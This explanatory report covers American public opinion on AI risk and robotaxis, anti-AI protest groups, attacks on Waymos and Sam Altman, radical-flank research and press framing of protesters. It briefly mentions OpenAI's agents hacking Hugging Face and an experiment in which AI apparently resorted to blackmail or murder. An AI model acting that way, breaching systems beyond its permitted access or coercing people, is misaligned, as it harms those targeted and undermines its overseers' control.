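The requirement would also remove most of the reason to run a robotaxi, because a Waymo with a paid operator has all the labour costs of a taxi plus the cost of its sensors and software. The bills are partly the safety measures that unions present them as, but they would come close to a ban. A legislator worried mainly about another blackout could instead require enough remote staff for an emergency and a quick way for firefighters to move a stalled car. A legislator who wants to protect drivers' incomes would have to defend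 the operator rule on those grounds or find another way to pay the people the cars replace.

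## What the public thinks of AI, robotaxis and the protesters

Most Americans want AI developed more slowly, and most would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. People can hold these views without approving of those who block doors or burn cars. They can also feel differently about AI and robotaxis. Someone who fears superintelligence may enjoy riding in a Waymo, and a taxi driver may want Waymo gone but find talk of extinction silly.

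### How worried are people about AI?

In a poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

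Two polls in September 2026 included questions about the risk of human extinction from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question included both "could" and "potentially", people could say yes even if they thought extinction very unlikely. From 13 to 15 September, the polling firm Public First, working for Politico, asked 2,064 adults how big the risk was. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a "moderate" one. The figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* is the total of all three groups.

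In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned", and in Politico's, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction. A little over a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and about as many others are uneasy about it.

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries: Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Across all six countries, an average of 12% thought humanity's destruction was almost certain, while between 22% and 33% in each saw very little or no risk, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian summary, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

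In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports the same order of fears. PauseAI and Stop AI were founded mainly over the fear of autonomous AI, but they can still find support among people who don't share it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A large majority for regulation therefore doesn't show that most people accept the extinction argument.

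The alarming news of 2026 seems to have changed people's general view of AI less than one might expect. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By late September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, the figure was 53%. But a question about daily life may miss the worry those two events caused, because someone can expect AI to be useful at work next week and still fear what it might do in ten years.

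Polls differ on which age group is most worried about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60. But AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that only 41% of those under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. The institute asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and young people may feel a lot of both. It also recruited from online panels that anyone can join, and each age group had only a few hundred people.

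### A pause wins or loses depending on the alternative

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause is "broadly popular with the US public". Some polls support his claim. The Future of Life Institute (2025), PauseAI's largest funder, found that just under two-thirds of adults favour an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But support falls when pollsters offer a milder option.

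The table also uses a poll of registered voters from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The first two answers to Quinnipiac's question about pace come from its release, and the other two come from *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* in Egypt's El Balad.

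| Poll | People asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| The same survey | The same voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
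| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% to 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Is slowing down a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down; keep the current pace; speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |

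The two results from the AI Policy Institute are the most useful because the same people answered both questions within minutes of each other. The proposed ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is close to what PauseAI wants. Respondents preferred the ban to having no rules by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 45.

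The institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. That seems right, though few people would find the option without regulation attractive as worded, because it left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. PauseAI could also object that nobody told respondents why standards might not be enough. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, that is a pause on superintelligence. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster doesn't mention any drawbacks, and many of the same people turned down a ban.

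Politico's question also made a pause easier to support, but in a different way. According to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the option described AI as already good enough, so people who were content with today's chatbots could choose it even if they had no fears about AI. Support was still only 48% in the United States, and between 45% and 51% across the six countries.

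A permanent ban, which Stop AI wants, has much less support. CBS News reports that very few Americans would stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose "stop", but that option meant a halt only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Another 47% wanted to slow down, so more than three-quarters were dissatisfied with the present pace. A politician who promised only to slow AI would please more of them than one who promised to halt it.

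When pollsters make people choose between safety and leading in AI, large majorities choose safety. Reuters/Ipsos respondents preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of the world by 73% to 23%, and Quinnipiac's preferred safety to staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents also called it important to keep competing with China, and most people told CBS that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Many Americans evidently want both safety and competition with China, and a pause by one country would force them to choose. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% told Politico they wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, while voters on the left favored a pause by 58% to 28%.

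Support for independent safety standards depends less on such details. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet them even if that slowed development.

Some 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% supported a local ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% supported one when the alternative came with safety rules and retraining for workers.

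### Robotaxis: widespread fear and growing use

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% were very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

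Part of that gap exists because nervous people don't order robotaxis. A survey by the car-sales company Cox Automotive partly avoids this problem by asking riders whether they had changed their minds. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% said they thought better of self-driving cars after riding in one. This is better evidence that riding reassures people, although the riders had still chosen to ride and had to remember what they used to think. A researcher could settle the question by giving free rides to people chosen at random, including frightened people who agreed to go.

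Cox also found that about one American in five had ridden in a robotaxi, four times Pew's figure. That can't be right for the whole country, because a fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people. Waymo gave about 20 million trips in 2024 and 2025 together, and at 400,000 a week it would have given about 16 million more by October 2026, many of them to regular customers. Perhaps Cox surveyed mostly people who were shopping for a car or lived in cities with robotaxis. Even Pew's 5%, or about 13 million people, looks a little high, and some respondents may have been thinking of a Tesla with a driver in it.

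Robotaxis are more popular in San Francisco, where people see them every day. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in May 2026, described in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 30% to 25% among self-described progressives, while moderates approved by 54% to 10%. Safe Street Rebel's complaints about traffic and corporate power therefore have an audience in the city, but most voters don't share the group's hostility to the cars.

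People in Los Angeles are more doubtful. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of the county between 20 February and 10 May. Only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, and most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The two surveys can't be compared directly, because one asked registered voters whether the cars were good overall and the other asked county residents about safety, which people can doubt even if they think the cars are a good thing. Large parts of the county are also outside Waymo's service area.

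A June poll in Texas fits the idea that people trust robotaxis more when they are familiar with them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, 36% of people in Austin considered the cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin had robotaxis before the other two cities, but its residents also had more reason for alarm, because Waymos there repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The group behind the poll, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, campaigns for tighter rules.

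Waymo began mapping Toronto's streets in October 2026 but carries no passengers there yet. In a November poll in the city by Liaison Strategies, 71% said they would choose a car with a driver and 15% a Waymo if each ride cost $20 and both cars arrived at the same time. When the Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27%, according to HeadTopics' *Poll*. Only 36% supported paid driverless rides and 51% opposed them, although 64% would allow testing with a human at the wheel. Britons may be even harder to persuade. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, they were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy.

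Waymo's trips tripled in 2025 even though most people are afraid of robotaxis. By Pew's figures, 23% of American adults, or about 60 million people, are at least somewhat comfortable with them, far more than Waymo has cars to serve. The company can keep growing for years without winning over anyone who is afraid. Its ridership is good evidence that a minority accepts robotaxis enough to pay for them, but it reveals little about what everyone else thinks.

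YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo got worse during 2026, while more of them would consider using it. Waymo opened in new cities that year, which would make more people consider it regardless of what they thought of how its cars behaved around school buses and roadworks.

None of these polls shows whether the people who fear AI are the same people who dislike robotaxis. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the Chronicle that some progressives might oppose the cars because they distrust big companies or find AI distasteful. That is plausible, but to test it a pollster would have to ask the same people about both AI and robotaxis.

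### Hardly anyone has asked about the protesters

Pollsters do not appear to have published any poll on whether people have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, or whether they approve of them. They also do not appear to have asked the public about blocking an AI company's doors, burning a Waymo or attacking an executive.

Reporters have filled the gap with online comments. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, found several X users who called the firebombing of Altman's home "justified" and one who called the attacker a hero. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, an AFP story, describes many people on TikTok playing down or excusing recent violence. In San Francisco, some bystanders cheered a man attacking an occupied Waymo.

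We can't tell from these reactions how common such views are. If 100,000 American adults liked a post praising the attack, they would make up fewer than one in 2,500 adults in the country. People horrified by the attack also had less reason to joke about it online.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust these leaders without sympathizing with those who attack them.

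If someone polls the public on violence, the wording will matter even more than it does for a pause. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) showed that vague questions and inattentive respondents had badly inflated earlier estimates. Some respondents took "violence" to mean a shove at a rally, and others clicked at random. The typical earlier estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5%, and theirs was 2.9%. A pollster who asks whether "attacks on AI" are ever justified will probably get an alarmingly high number that is a poor measure of support for violence.

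### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

Without polls on AI protesters, the best evidence on how the public might react to them comes from research on other movements. Much of it concerns the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals can help its moderates by making them look reasonable or hurt them by discrediting everyone who shares the cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments on how a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones. The experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, had 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying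 property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

The researchers also varied the second group's aims, and found that radical tactics produced the effect but radical aims alone did not. This casts some doubt on PauseAI US's hope that lawfully demanding a pause will make milder safety measures look reasonable. It doesn't refute that hope, because the experiments measured support for groups rather than policies.

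Two of the same researchers, Feinberg and Willer, had earlier worked with Chloe Kovacheff on *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), which reported experiments about animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics lowered people's support for the movement, because people identified less with those taking part. The two papers are compatible because a protester who smashes something becomes less popular but can make a calmer group more popular, provided that people know about the calmer group and can tell the two apart.

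Other experiments give mixed results. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises two studies. In the first, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, 455 Americans read an invented newspaper article about two groups campaigning to ban fracking in a Utah county, and the main result was lower support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who read about extreme climate protesters disliked them, but were more concerned about the climate afterwards, and more willing to act, than people who read about moderate ones.

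Social Change Lab, a British research group, studied a real campaign because reading about an imaginary group is not much like being stuck behind a roadblock. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. For *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,415 people before the blockade and again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose by roughly three percentage points, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

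The three-point gain was small, but respectable given that it followed a week of action by another group. However, the study had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit was going on at the same time. The researchers also saw signs of polarisation. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports on an earlier set of three surveys, of about 2,000 people each, which found that disruptive protests in the spring of 2022 had not reduced support for the climate cause.

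Public opinion is also only a step towards changing policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked main roads. The public disliked the group, and the group said its direct action had failed. But its protests made home insulation a much bigger issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk about AI risk, argues that campaigns to raise an issue's profile often work. It cites nearly 300 interest groups credited with a measurable effect on American policy since 1945, though that total leaves out groups that tried and failed.

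No one seems to have run a similar study of AI protests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, discusses a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, which measured the willingness of 3,467 British adults to act over different harms from AI. Other research by the group, which Transformer saw, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This research could help PauseAI choose its messages, but it doesn't show whether PauseAI gains or loses support when Stop AI blocks a door.

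### When cars burn or an executive is attacked

Stop AI's blockades are the closest match to the protest in the M25 study, since both were non-violent, disruptive and openly part of a movement. On that evidence, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI is probably too gloomy about such tactics, though his own group may benefit less from them. Friends of the Earth had been famous for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway, whereas PauseAI is small and many people would struggle to tell its name from Stop AI's. A blockade can hardly make moderates more popular among people who have never heard of them. Social Change Lab itself thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily distinguish the radicals from the moderates.

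The burning Waymos are a worse match because nobody has linked the fires to an anti-AI group. PauseAI could gain or lose from them only if the public wrongly assumed a connection. If anyone benefits from the contrast, the drivers' unions are more likely to, since they oppose the same cars lawfully.

Rogers warned that violence can "bring the whole movement down" by tarnishing it, and there is some evidence for this. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It found that non-violent protests drew attention to civil rights and raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violent ones turned public concern towards law and order. Wasow estimated that the violent protests moved between about 1.5% and 8% of white voters to the Republicans in 1968. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support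 for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. Both studies concern mass unrest over racial injustice, which is very different from one man's attempt to kill someone with a firebomb.

The peaceful groups had good reason to condemn the attack on Altman, and the research suggests that doing so was also good strategy, because moderates gain only if people see them as separate from radicals. That separation was harder than usual to establish because Daniel Moreno-Gama had posted on PauseAI's forum and, according to Duffy and AFP, had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The moderators told him it would, and he didn't come back. Also, days before the attack, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres. AFP reported no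 demonstrable link between the attacks, but a person who saw both on the news in the same week could easily have assumed one.

There is no sign that the violence made Americans view AI more favorably. In September, the share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society was the highest since the pollster began asking in March, and Quinnipiac's figures barely changed between March and September. But other events in those months may also have affected opinion, and neither pollster asked about PauseAI, which may have lost support without anyone measuring it.

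## How the press and politicians describe the protests

Most people have never met an AI protester or seen anyone attack a Waymo, so their opinions of both depend largely on what reporters and politicians tell them. Some reporters and politicians describe the protesters as dangerous fanatics, and others as harmless eccentrics, modern Luddites or ordinary people with a fair complaint. Since the summer of 2026, a few have described them as prophets whom events proved right.

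Nobody seems to have studied systematically how the press covers AI protests. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a comparison of coverage in six countries, found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets stress different risks from AI and describe those risks in politicised language. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers, all of which compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Neither study deals with protesters. The comparisons below rest on selected articles, which can show that the evidence doesn't fully support a label but not how often journalists use it.

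### Two headlines for one arrest

On 13 April 2026, three days after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, two Associated Press reporters wrote about the accused man in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home opposed AI* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). They took their account of his views from court documents, and the wire headline named those documents as the source. Fortune ran the story as *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* and ended the headline with "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The word "doomer" does not appear in the article. Reporters seldom write their own headlines, so an editor at Fortune probably added it.

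The label "doomer" has some basis. The document that police allegedly found on Daniel Moreno-Gama discusses "our impending extinction". *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a Substack account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he wrote these things, he was a doomer in the usual sense. But Fortune used "accused" for the firebomb while stating his beliefs as fact, although the evidence for both came from the prosecution. "Opposed AI" describes his motive nearly as well without grouping him with people who mostly march, write and lobby. By the next day, the Associated Press headline gave only the charge, attempted murder.

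That week Fortune also published Nolan's (2026) newsletter *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*. Its full headline included the claim that the sentiment was "starting to turn violent". Anti-AI sentiment includes annoyance at data centres and worry about jobs. Two attacks that month, with no demonstrable link between them, are weak evidence that any of it was turning violent.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack on OpenAI's chief executive. Soon after the attack, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", who want governments to restrain OpenAI.

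### Rage, protest and a war on machines

In January 2026 a man punched the windows of Doug Fulop's Waymo and threatened to kill the passengers for "giving money to a robot". SFist and Futurism both retold the story from a New York Times report. SFist introduced it as "anti-AI rage", while Futurism called the attacker an "irate protestor" and mentioned other "anti-Waymo protestors" who take advantage of the cars' caution.

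The man was certainly enraged, but one remark about a robot doesn't show that his rage was about AI. The word "protestor" is harder to defend, because a protest normally has a demand or at least an audience, and he is not known to have had a demand. Futurism used the same word for the people in the Stop the AI Race march in March, which had an organiser, a route and a specific request to each company. Someone who read both articles could conclude that the marchers and the man at the window belonged to one movement. SFist at least described mass attacks over lost jobs as a future possibility.

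Kotaku, a video-game site, joked about the attack in East Hollywood that July in an article titled *Shirtless Man Starts Butlerian Jihad Against Waymo In East Hollywood* (Gach, 2026). In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient war that rid humanity of thinking machines. The joke depends on the man having a cause, and there is no evidence that he had one. Gach did not claim to know his motive and suggested that the attack might have been performance art or a mental health crisis. Strangers online gave the attack a political meaning, and one wrote that everyone has a part to play in "combating the surveillance state".

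### The burning Waymo as a symbol

The New Republic treated the Waymos burned in Los Angeles in June 2025 more seriously. It said in a subheading that it was "no accident" that the burned vehicles were driverless, but conceded in the essay that "nobody really knows why Waymos were vandalized." It listed possible motives, including the nonpolitical one that Waymos had been honking at each other outside apartment buildings at 4 a.m.

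The essay mainly argues that readers can understand what a robotaxi stands for without knowing what any protester was thinking. The essayist sees it as a symbol of an attempt by the richest people on earth to get rid of employees. That is a reasonable way to write about a symbol, since a photograph can mean something to millions of people that it never meant to whoever lit the fire. But "no accident" is a claim about what the attackers chose, and the essay gives no evidence for it.

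Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, instead cited the same pictures of burned-out cars as proof that mass migration unravels societies. Nobody has identified the people who burned the cars, so Miller could not have known whether any were migrants. Both he and the essayist used the wreckage to support a view they would have held anyway.

The New Republic had little sympathy for the extinction argument either. It presented warnings that AI might enslave humanity as grandiose industry claims that distract from what the industry's products do now. Its writer could see the appeal of burning a robotaxi but did not connect it with the cause of PauseAI and Stop AI.

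A news report can also link the protests to robotaxis through a small descriptive detail. Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco on 17 September 2026 to ask for a pause and a treaty. Africanews wrote that the marchers passed a Waymo, "highlighting the growing presence of AI in everyday life", an interpretation that came from the reporter rather than the marchers.

### Eccentrics, or people with a point?

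That march also shows how much the description of a protest depends on who reports it. Torrez (2026), reporting for the local television station KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in the morning who had come to express "disapproval of artificial intelligence". Africanews reported dozens and explained that they wanted international limits on the most advanced systems. Politicians can support or reject a treaty, but they can do little about general disapproval of AI.

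*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), published on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, puts the word "protests" in quotation marks. It seems to describe the same march as the other accounts, though it dates the march to Friday and they date it to Thursday. Matching T-shirts and robot costumes show that somebody planned the event, as matching T-shirts on a union picket line do, but planning is not evidence that the marchers' fears are fake.

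The marchers are partly responsible for looking eccentric. Signs at Anthropic's offices in November 2026 read "RSI - Really stupid idea", according to Africanews' *US* (2026). Costumes and puns attract cameras and make a frightening subject easier to approach, but they also make it easy for reporters to write about the costumes instead of the marchers' demands. Africanews mentioned the signs and also reported that the marchers wanted strict regulation, public accountability and human control.

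In some more sympathetic coverage, the protesters speak for the public. As the July march passed the baseball stadium, Sloan thought that most of the fans inside probably agreed more with the marchers' argument than with the AI companies' aims. Polls partly support this. Most Americans want AI slowed down, but many of them prefer safety rules to the pause the marchers wanted. In a discussion of online enthusiasm for young men who attack chief executives, Transformer quotes the technology journalist Brian Merchant, who thinks the appeal goes well beyond AI safety, to a view of AI billionaires as "all but unaccountable" to democracy. That complaint is fair whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, but it doesn't excuse an attack.

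Critics on the left often share the protesters' complaints about AI companies but reject their fear of extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption ignores data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This criticism fits the executives better than the marchers, who have protested about rents, layoffs and energy use as well as extinction.

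### Who were the Luddites?

A guest on a podcast hosted by Zershaaneh Qureshi said that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label a person can have in Silicon Valley, and described it as shorthand for a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. "Luddite" is an older word for such a person, though it misrepresents the original Luddites.

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and about 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who probably never existed. The movement began among stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, who earned their living on the stocking frame, a machine that was more than 200 years old by then. The knitters objected to certain employers rather than to machinery as such. These employers used wide frames to make cheap, badly finished stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship and cut wages.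 The knitters often smashed these employers' frames and spared those of others. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth, attacked machines that did their work with far fewer men. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms.

Many of these workers had first asked Parliament, without success, to enforce or strengthen the rules of their trades. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a frame punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. That April, Luddites in Yorkshire shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January, three of them for his murder. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", because workers who could not legally form a union used it to pressure their employers.

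Among today's opponents of AI and robotaxis, drivers have the grievance closest to the Luddites'. They too know a trade, expect a machine to take it and have asked the authorities for protection, but they are not known to have broken anything. The people who smash Waymos resemble the Luddites only in destroying machines. None of them is known to have lost work to a robotaxi or to have told Waymo what it could do to make the attacks stop. A crowd that burns whichever car is nearest also differs from the Luddites, who chose which knitting frames to break based on how the owners behaved.

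The Luddite label fits PauseAI and Stop AI worst. The Luddites feared that particular machines would make them poor, whereas these groups fear that future AI will kill everyone. PauseAI also accepts the AI that people already use. Merchant, who wrote the Luddite history *Blood in the Machine*, uses the name with respect, but most people who call a protester a Luddite mean that the protester is afraid of technology.

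### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, argued that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors. Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, among them Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and calls the result a top-down movement.

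Wealthy donors do fund work on AI risk. AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of the focus on extinction, reports in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The street protests are also linked to these donors, because Buterin is the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI.

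Most of the money did not go to protests, however. Some of it paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Weiss-Blatt's total is right, PauseAI's entire budget since 2023 is about 0.06% of it. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article with much larger figures, from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group: $5.9 billion spent, another $37.8 billion pledged and more than $611 million in political donations. These totals may include a lot of money unrelated to AI. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and Moskovitz gave millions to defeat Trump in 2016, when few voters had heard of the risk of extinction from AI.

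Donors and advocacy groups have also paid for media meant to persuade people. The Washington Post story describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online video makers to devote 60% of their output during it to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total over two years, while an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that one of his had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. The video described a real experiment, and the new title named the most alarming detail in it.

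Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defends the sponsorships by arguing that the public knows too little about the danger and gets much of its information from online video. Green took the money but still leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

To show that donors created public distrust of AI, Sacks would need evidence that distrust follows their spending. He pointed out that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. But in the same survey the share was also low in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), where the donors have presumably spent much less on persuading people. Americans also don't seem to have adopted the donors' main fear, which is human extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation, which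 works on AI safety and would have preferred a different result, found that the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI.

Adelstein also replies, rightly, that wealthy people's agreement with a warning isn't an argument against it. The same applies to the other side's claims. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump insult their opponents as "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The best known is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over 80 times what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on media each year. Safety advocates have other money too, though, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulation.

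Nathan Leamer, who complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem" pushing doomerism, directs Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, reports that the super PAC is linked to fake accounts that mock its opponents. An account called "Doomers are dumb" appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and it began posting constantly about AI around the time the group started to campaign. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove who ran the account. Johnston also has a side in this dispute, since he runs a watchdog group that has often criticised OpenAI.

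AI's wealthy backers are hard to sort into friends and enemies of the industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists them beside Altman, who put $14 million of his own money into a study of unconditional cash payments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries that people in AI safety are "too cozy" with AI companies, nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

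Others accuse the companies themselves of spreading fear. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that Dario Amodei and Altman support slowing AI down because the cost of complying with new rules would ruin their smaller competitors. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging to be regulated. On the left, Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026) complains of being "inundated" by the AI industry.

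Large companies sometimes benefit from rules that small ones can't afford, so the suspicion is reasonable. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, and that the most worried employees keep resigning in order to speak. A company that wanted to spread fear would let them talk. The theory explains the protesters even less well, because they want to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training more powerful models at all, which would hardly help a company hoping to dominate the market.

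### Did the coverage change in 2026?

Before the summer of 2026, officials and some journalists described fear of extinction as a fashion that had passed. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sacks as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as calling the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, which described how people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

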